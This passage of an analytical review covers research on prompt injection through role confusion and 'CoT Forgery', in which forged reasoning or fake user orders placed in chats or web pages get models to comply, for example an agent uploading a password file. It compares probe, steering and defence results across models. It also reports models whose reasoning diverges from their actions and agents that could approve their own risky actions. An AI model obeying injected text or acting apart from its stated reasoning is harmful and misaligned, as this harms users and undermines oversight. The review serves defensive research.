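The regression also shows that, at the same Userness, the odds of success are about 4.4 times as high for a framing that names the user as for one that names a tool. At 20% Userness, the chance of success is 47% with the user framing and 17% with the tool framing. The claimed role therefore has an effect that the probe score doesn't capture, which complicates the researchers' argument that role confusion is the cause.

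### Ye's argument for a cause

Mogford had objected that a probe might work like a thermometer, which shows who has a fever, though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure them. Role confusion could likewise accompany a successful attack without causing it.

Ye's reply concerns the 212 framings, which Ye considers the cleaner experiment. It runs as follows:

1. With the command fixed, Userness and success rise together, and Userness is a proxy for role confusion.
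2. When two things are correlated, the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.
3. Success can't cause Userness, because the researchers measure Userness before the model writes anything.
4. Anything that caused both would have to vary with the real role tags when the words stay the same, respond to false claims about the source, and influence whether the model complies.
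5. The only realistic thing that fits this description is the role the model perceives, or some component of it.
6. So role confusion causes prompt injection to succeed.

Ye compares this to the method of instrumental variables, which economists use when they can't control a supposed cause directly. Suppose a health service sends vaccination reminders to randomly chosen patients, and those patients later have less flu than the rest. If the reminders (the instrument) affect flu only by getting more people vaccinated, the difference is evidence that the vaccine works. If they also lead people to wash their hands more, the difference might have nothing to do with the vaccine.

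In the agent experiment, the framing is the instrument, perceived role is the supposed cause and the upload is the outcome. The experiment meets two of the method's requirements, because the researchers assigned framings at random and the framings clearly changed Userness. The third requirement is that a framing affects the upload only through perceived role, and testing the first two can't establish that.

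The argument assumes this in Premise 4, which posits a single internal feature that responds to both tags and false claims and also drives compliance. But a framing could separately raise Userness and make the model comply. The framing would then be the common cause of both, and the feature behind compliance wouldn't have to respond to role tags.

Some candidates for a second effect are easy to dismiss, such as the model responding to whatever follows the break that a message header creates in the page. Headers that name a tool create a similar break, but framings that name a tool had lower odds of success.

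A harder case is a model that correctly represents the command as part of a web page but believes the page's claim that the user wants it done. An office worker could make the same mistake by believing a note that reads "your manager needs this today", even though he knows it came from a stranger. Ye could count such a belief as part of perceived role. Premise 5 would then still hold, but the conclusion would be weaker than the paper's claim that the model mistakes who is speaking.

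The published numbers don't show why the claimed role still has an effect in the regression. Framings may work through a second route besides perceived role. Or perceived role may be the only route, but if Userness measures it imperfectly, the claimed role would make up for some of the error.

Raising Userness in very different ways and comparing the results could help tell them apart. According to the write-up, praise makes an injection more user-like and more successful, and so does swearing, especially if the real user has sworn earlier in the conversation. If a ten-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 whether it came from a header, praise or swearing, it would be much more plausible that all three work through perceived role alone. If the factor varied widely, at least some of them would have to work in another way as well.

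The argument is weaker for CoT Forgery itself, because the test there relies on destyling, which changes much more than perceived role. The better causal evidence comes from fake user orders in web pages, and applying it to forged reasoning assumes that the two attacks work alike.

The same difficulty affects the finding that gpt-oss-20b represents early text as system text whatever its tag. Even a system message at the start loses Systemness rapidly from one token to the next. Ye and colleagues use this to explain why models follow long system messages less reliably. But position could also affect behaviour because a model's attention to its instructions may fade over a long text, as earlier researchers had suggested. That would weaken the system message even if the model correctly recognised it as system text.

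### Changing the activations directly

A more direct test changes the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations as it processes the text, for instance to make it represent a passage as more like reasoning. If role confusion causes compliance, and the direction captures that confusion, steering should change the attack's success rate.

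Ye says the team got good steering results at first, then found that they "weren't robust" and did not test much further. Ye was replying to Mogford, whose replication, posted on 29 June 2026, also included steering experiments.

Mogford steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction as it read the styled and destyled forgeries for the same 16 requests. When steering brought both kinds of text to a CoTness of about 93%, the styled forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the destyled ones 25%. At first, this difference at the same CoTness seemed to count against role confusion.

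Mogford then tested steering with a new direction, the difference between the activations of successful and refused attacks, which ought to affect compliance if anything does. Steering destyled forgeries towards success changed their success rate from 25% to 19%, a difference of one request and in the wrong direction. Steering styled forgeries towards refusal lowered their rate from 75% to 62%, a difference of two requests. The method had shown no real power to change the model's decisions, so its failure with the reasoning direction was very weak evidence that role confusion did not cause compliance, and Mogford withdrew that claim.

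A stronger method, activation patching, replaces the activations from one run with those from another. When Mogford replaced the activations of styled forgeries with those of their destyled versions, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so damaging a forgery's representation was enough to reduce the attack's success, even if the damage had nothing to do with roles.

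In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason why steering can fail. They trained probes to tell whether a model treats a command as an instruction to carry out or as material to work on, such as a note to summarise. This sense of role differs slightly from the one in the tags. The probes might have learned to rely on quotation marks, but on Qwen-2.5-7B they did well even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role.

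They then took 100 pairs of requests, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and copied activations from one request to the other only along the role direction. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98% of pairs, while copying everything except the role direction changed it in 4 to 7%. A probe can therefore detect the role at a depth where editing it has no visible effect. If gpt-oss-20b behaves similarly, steering at a layer where a probe works well might do nothing even if the perceived role affects compliance.

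The tool-choice result doesn't show that mistakes about roles change behaviour, since both requests in each pair were genuine instructions. The direction evidently encodes information besides role. Yu and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, in which they reduced the role signal at layer 24 during attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. They found no clear effect in a smaller model of the same family.

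### Results that differ between models

Russinovich (2026) tested the paper's claim more closely in *CounterSteer*, while developing a defence at Microsoft. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers examined, and steering along the role direction alone changed the success rate. These results support Ye and colleagues' claim for the model they studied most.

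On Qwen3-30B, the same measurements did not support them. Userness didn't predict which injections would succeed, and steering along the role direction had no effect on the success rate. Steering along a direction fitted to the difference between obeyed and resisted injections did change this model's decisions, which shows that the method can work on it and makes the negative result much more informative than Mogford's. This model, too, had represented user-style text inside tool tags as the user's, so a model can apparently confuse roles without the confusion determining whether it obeys.

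Even the result for gpt-oss-20b doesn't quite match the simple account. In 96% of cases, the model represented the injected text as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it. Attacks still succeeded more often when the injected text had higher Userness, but a shift in degree was enough, and the model did not have to represent the text as more user-like than its surroundings.

Evidence from two newer models is mixed. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and measured how well Systemness separated 2,000 injections from 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen, the score was 0.82 for successful injections and 0.63 for failed ones, where 0.5 is chance. On Gemma, the gap was much smaller, 0.80 against 0.76. Some of the difference between successful and failed injections may come from the attacks themselves,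 because the researchers had replaced some failed injections with reworded ones that worked, and these make up about two-fifths of Gemma's successes. A measure of how far the model's attention moved away from the user's instruction identified successful attacks better on both models, with scores of 0.95 and 0.89.

In another kind of attack, the model may decide to comply too late for a probe on the prompt to detect the decision. The attacker leaves the agent's choice of tool alone and changes only a detail, such as the address to which it sends a legitimate email. Russinovich found that probes on the injected text and the rest of the prompt could barely predict whether this would work, scoring 0.45 to 0.53. At the point where the model wrote the altered detail, the score was 0.82 to 0.90. Between these two points, the model had quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted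 it, typically about 1,300 characters into its output.

That sequence resembles CoT Forgery, in which gpt-oss-20b repeats the forged logic in a new chain of thought before it complies. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the forgery only as the model read it. A further experiment could probe the model again as it restates the forged conclusion, and compare styled forgeries that succeed with those that fail. This would show whether the decision to comply depends on the first reading or on what the model does with the passage afterwards.

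## Defences, and what they cost

The cheapest defence against CoT Forgery is to warn the model about it. Cui has described a quick test in which the team added a system message telling three of the 2025 models to look out for fabricated user messages, especially spoofed reasoning. They then repeated the attack using ClearHarm, another collection of harmful requests. The attack's success rates were as follows:

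| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

Cui calls the effect negligible. With a few hundred requests or fewer, chance could explain the whole of o4-mini's drop.

The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still didn't recognise the forgery. Cui concludes that they heeded the system message but failed to see that the passage was forged. This makes sense, because a warning about forgeries is little use to a model that mistakes the passage for its own reasoning. But a model can also state a rule and then fail to apply it, as the hijacked agent did with the rule against uploading secrets.

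A warning may help more when a model is better at recognising its own text. Even when warned, gpt-oss-120b rarely detects changes to its reasoning, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 detected nearly all prefills when given the right prompt.

### How newer models do

By June 2026, the leading closed models mostly resisted CoT Forgery. Ye and colleagues think these models resist it by distrusting their own reasoning, reacting with something like "this doesn't sound like my thinking", and still don't perceive roles correctly.

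Ye, commenting as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks teaches models to give all role privileges less weight. As anecdotal support, Ye says that models that notice tampering with their own turns also seem to resist injections better. Outsiders can't run role probes on closed models, so only the developers could check whether role perception has improved.

The claim also leaves out open models. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss-20b in 2025 still has the same weights, and OpenAI can't update them remotely.

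Independent tests of newer models have mostly measured prompt injection or jailbreaks in general, so they can't confirm how well these models resist CoT Forgery. They do show how much a failure rate depends on the test. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had three frontier models attack each other over several turns. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models with instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included a set of attacks on agents doing what appears to be legal work. The May 2026 test that Ye and colleagues cite used automated attacks. GPT-5.4 appears in all four:

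| Test | GPT-5.4 | A Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | 9.5% | 7.9% (Opus 4.6) |
| *INFUSE* | 12.6% | 8.4% (Haiku 4.5) |
| May 2026 paper cited by Ye and colleagues | 25% | 11% (Opus 4.5) |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | 58–59% | 9.5–12.5% (Opus 4.6) |

GPT-5.4's failure rate varies sixfold, so none of these figures represents its overall vulnerability. A low rate doesn't always mean a good defence. In the legal tasks, attacks on OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model succeeded only 31% of the time, about half the rate for GPT-5.4. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes this to the model's limited context, which made it miss the injected text.

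Averages can also hide opposite weaknesses. In one part of *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 failed to protect a secret in 30 of 60 contests but never gave in to an attacker who claimed invented authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to protect the secret in 3 contests and gave in to invented authority in 26. Giving in to invented authority is closer to role confusion than failing to protect a secret is, so Opus 4.6's result is mildly encouraging, though it doesn't show whether the model perceived where the text came from or recognised the trick.

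Prompt injections succeed much more often when the attacker can retry. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for injections against Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate is much lower, so some test cases must have been far harder to attack than others. In over a third of cases, all hundred attempts failed.

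Developers have since reported better results. OpenAI said in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which the agent finds in outside material (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). About one indirect injection in 35 therefore still worked. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks in general and found that the strongest type of automated attack succeeded on 5.0% of harmful aims against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. The researchers used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5.

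Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 became better at resisting injections in web pages and tool results but worse at resisting them in text that users paste in. Role tags do little against ordinary injections in pasted text, because that text is part of the user's message and is correctly tagged as the user's. Even a model that perceived roles perfectly would have to work out which parts of the message were the user's own request. Forged reasoning in pasted text should be easier to reject, because the user tag shows that the model didn't write it.

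### The objection to learned distrust

Ye and colleagues consider learned distrust a safety problem in its own right. If a model can't tell from the tag who wrote a passage, it can distrust forgeries only by distrusting everything that reads like reasoning, including its own chain of thought.

The researchers expect a defence that relies on the model spotting forged reasoning to be brittle, because an attacker can keep changing a forgery until it no longer looks suspicious. They also expect it to use some of the model's capacity, since the model must keep checking whether its real reasoning is legitimate. They don't measure how much capacity this takes, and the amount could be small.

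The more serious drawback concerns oversight. People monitor a model by reading its chain of thought to learn what it is likely to do and why, which works only to the extent that the model acts on what it writes. If a model has learned to discount its reasoning, a monitor may read a plan that the model then doesn't follow.

Ye and colleagues extend the argument to other roles. An agent that resists data theft by treating uploads as suspicious will also hesitate when its own user asks for an upload. The agent then follows its own judgement of what seems allowed instead of the person with the authority to decide.

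*INFUSE* provides some evidence that resisting attacks can make a model less useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower attack success rates, but it completed only 53% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75% without an attack. The model may have been too suspicious, but the injected text may also have distracted it.

Learned suspicion also doesn't help when nobody is attacking. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something in its own answer that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent could approve its own risky action this way. To avoid this, the model would need to know that it wrote the text itself. Software could also prevent self-approval by requiring the user to press a button, which the model can't do by writing text.

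### Why a model should still check its reasoning

No model seems to act on its reasoning unconditionally, but much of the objection depends on a comparison with one that does. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly recovered when someone altered their chains of thought. This ability is valuable for ordinary work, because a model that can't abandon a wrong step will carry the mistake into its answer.

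Training can make models better at recovering from flawed reasoning. Peng, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of ordinary prompts and prompts followed by the start of a deliberately flawed chain of thought. The planted reasoning leaned towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the model had to recover and give a safe and helpful answer to earn a high reward. The trained models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. They kept their reasoning ability and didn't need longer chains of thought.

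This training puts flawed reasoning in the model's own turn, whereas CoT Forgery puts it in a user's message or a web page. The training could still help against forgeries, because it teaches the model to reject a bad conclusion whoever wrote it. A model might still mistake the forgery for its own reasoning but refuse anyway. The training also works in both directions, so the model can't do well through general suspicion alone and has to judge whether the conclusion suits the request.

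The effect on oversight depends on whether the model's doubts appear in its reasoning. If a model writes that a rule about green shirts can't be right and then refuses, its reasoning explains the refusal, and a monitor learns more than if the model had never questioned the rule. If the model instead writes that the rule permits the request and then refuses without comment, the answer is safe but the reasoning is misleading.

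Silent correction does occur. Yong and Bach's retrained model often wrote excuses for complying and then refused, and the DeepSeek-R1 models often gave answers that corrected an inserted error without mentioning it. Both are examples of the gap between reasoning and action that worries Ye and colleagues.

The newer models they describe seem to behave differently. When a model writes that a passage doesn't sound like its own thinking, a monitor can read that doubt. Such doubt would be harmful if models also dismissed their genuine reasoning, and nobody seems to have published how often that happens. In the prefill study by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, at least, Claude Opus 4.5 never identified its own text as foreign.

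### Securing the label

Another approach is to make a text's source harder to fake. This means protecting more than role tags. In August 2026, researchers showed that the encrypted blocks providers use to return hidden reasoning to clients were also insecure, as Schneier (2026) reported in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*.

Providers could authenticate these blocks, for example with a cryptographic signature that ties each one to a particular conversation. This would stop a client from presenting a block that was altered or copied from another conversation as the model's reasoning. It wouldn't stop CoT Forgery, because the forged passage arrives as ordinary text in a user's message or a web page, and the software already labels it correctly. The attack works because the model gives the writing style more weight than the label.

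Some researchers have therefore tried to make the role label more prominent inside the model by marking every token with its role. Normally, a role tag appears only at the start and end of a message, so the model has to keep track of the role across all the tokens in between.

A model starts by converting each token $x_t$ into a list of numbers called its embedding, $E(x_t)$. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list $S(r_t)$, which the model learns for each role $r_t$:

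$$z_t = E(x_t) + S(r_t).$$

The model receives $z_t$ instead of the plain embedding, so the same word has a different initial representation in a system message than in a web page. An attacker can't change $S(r_t)$ by writing differently, because the software assigns the role. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy under attack rose by up to about 16% on one benchmark and 19% on another. Their models also followed ordinary instructions slightly better.

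*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a rotation instead of an addition. Instructions keep their usual embeddings, while the embeddings of data pass through a fixed rotation $R$ of 90 degrees:

$$z_t = E(x_t) \quad \text{for instructions}, \qquad z_t = R\,E(x_t) \quad \text{for data}.$$

The model only has to learn how to use the rotation. Zverev and colleagues found that their models were better at separating instructions from data and resisting injections, even without training on attacks.

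This design has only two categories, so it only partly addresses forged reasoning. A forgery in a web page would be marked as data, but one in a chat would presumably count as the user's instructions and get the same mark as the model's own reasoning. A defence against both versions of CoT Forgery would need a separate mark for reasoning.

### Getting the model to use it

An unforgeable mark helps only if the model relies on it. charlescye expects this to be the hard part, because models probably learn much of their role behaviour before they see a role tag. In early training text, style is often the best clue to who is speaking. Later training adds tags, but they nearly always agree with the style, so a model can do well without relying on them much.

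Training examples in which a passage's style and label disagree would change this. A developer could put reasoning-style text in user messages and user-style text in tool output, and reward the model only when it treats each passage according to its label. The swapped examples that Wang, Jiang and colleagues added to their training data did something similar on a small scale and made a small model much more resistant to hijacking.

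Hierarchy training and training against attacks don't necessarily include mismatches of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated common robustness tests, and that it uses GPT-Red's attacks to find weaknesses to fix. Such training covers many more attacks than people could write by hand. A model could still learn to recognise attacks by their appearance, unless they vary so widely that only the source of the text is a reliable clue.

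*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) teaches models this distinction more directly, by training them to read text in marked data blocks without following any instructions in it. Its tests compare these models with ordinary ones that receive the same hostile text in a conventional chat format, so the tests can't separate the effect of the markers from that of the training.

Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether a defence has improved role perception or only taught the model more attacks. If a defence works by improving perception, forged reasoning inside user tags should have low CoTness after training. If its CoTness stays near 79% but the model refuses, the model has probably learned to resist in some other way. Developers could run this check on their closed models, which would settle much of the disagreement about learned distrust.

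The probes might also work as an alarm. If text is tagged as a web page but its activations indicate a user, software could stop the agent before it writes anything. Ye and colleagues leave this possibility open. Such an alarm would go off for many harmless pages, such as a forum full of questions. It would also be less useful for a model like Qwen3-30B, in which Russinovich found that Userness didn't predict which injections would succeed.

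### Limiting what outside text can do

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes mistake the source, and limit the damage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, compared this approach with defences that try to keep the model from being misled. They used 510 injection attempts against DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an agent. The ranges below cover three sets of attacks, from fixed ones to ones that another model had refined:

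| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 33–48% |
| Special markers around tool output | 15–19% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 13–15% |
| A classifier that screens for injections | 3–4% |
| Restricting the available tools | 0.4% |

The markers are a plain-text version of stronger role labels, and they cut the attacks' success rate by more than half. Restricting the agent's tools left about 2 successful attacks in 510. With this defence, the agent chooses its tools based on the user's request, before it reads any outside text. An agent asked to summarise a web page, for example, has no tool for sending files, so it can't send one even if the page's text convinces it to try.

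Chen and colleagues seem to have refined their attacks without these defences in place. An attacker who adapted to the classifier might therefore get past it more often, but changing the text wouldn't give the model a tool it doesn't have.

Restricting the agent's tools doesn't help when the user's task requires the tool the attacker wants to misuse. If the user asks the agent to email a document, the attacker only has to change the address. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, injections that changed an email's recipient succeeded up to 88% of the time against GPT-5.2.

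*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed for such cases. It uses two language models. One reads the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other has no tools, and reads outside text when the program needs something from it, such as a date or a summary. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before each action, the software checks the action against a set of rules, such as one that allows a confidential document to go only to people who already have access to it.

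In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, CaMeL's program would fetch the web page, have the second model summarise it and show the result. The second model might fully accept the hidden order and the forged reasoning, but it couldn't upload anything, and the program would contain no upload step. Role confusion would still occur, but it wouldn't lead to the theft.

CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so Ye and colleagues understate it when they list CaMeL among the methods that detect or filter injections.

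CaMeL's main drawback is lost flexibility. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens. It is poorly suited to some tasks where the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. If someone asks the agent to do everything on a list that a colleague has emailed, for example, the program can't specify the steps in advance. Someone also has to write the rules, and a user who must approve too many exceptions may stop reading them.

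CaMeL also can't guarantee that the second model's answers are true, so a hostile page could still make the agent show its user a false summary.

It also offers no protection against CoT Forgery in chat, where the attacker is the user and the answer itself is harmful. A better safeguard there might be a separate model that checks the visible answer without seeing the forged passage, like the judge in the chat experiment. A provider could block the answers this model flags, but that would require extra computation and would wrongly block some answers.

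### Whether the problem has a solution

In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, Ye says the problem may be unsolvable. Cui argues that training against known attacks amounts to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no such list can be complete.

This is a good argument against relying on memorised attacks. It is weaker against training that teaches a model to use the label, because the label doesn't change when an attacker finds a new wording. The success of today's attacks doesn't show that such training must fail. Role tags already have some effect on the models' activations, and the per-token marks have produced measurable gains. Nobody seems to have published results from a large model trained from the start with such marks and with many examples whose style contradicted them. Until someone tries this, it will be hard to tell whether the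 limit is fundamental or results from how developers added roles to existing models.

Ye's doubts are more convincing if a solution means that no attack ever works. A language model infers what to do from its whole input, and nobody can test every input. Better role perception also wouldn't stop a user from persuading a model with a false story, or enable the model to identify which parts of a pasted document the user endorses.

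Most applications can tolerate some failures, but how many depends on what the model can do. A 3% failure rate might be tolerable for an agent that only summarises articles, but not for one that can move money, especially when an attacker can try again. Tramèr credits the progress of leading models to training and monitoring after release, but says this may still not be enough for highly sensitive uses.

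Ye advises organisations not to trust language models and to expect that anything an agent does could be unsafe. Ye admits that this isn't a great solution, since it gives up some of the convenience that makes agents attractive. However, developers can follow this advice without waiting for better role perception. In the agent experiment, it would have meant denying the agent access to the password file, since its only job was to summarise a web page.
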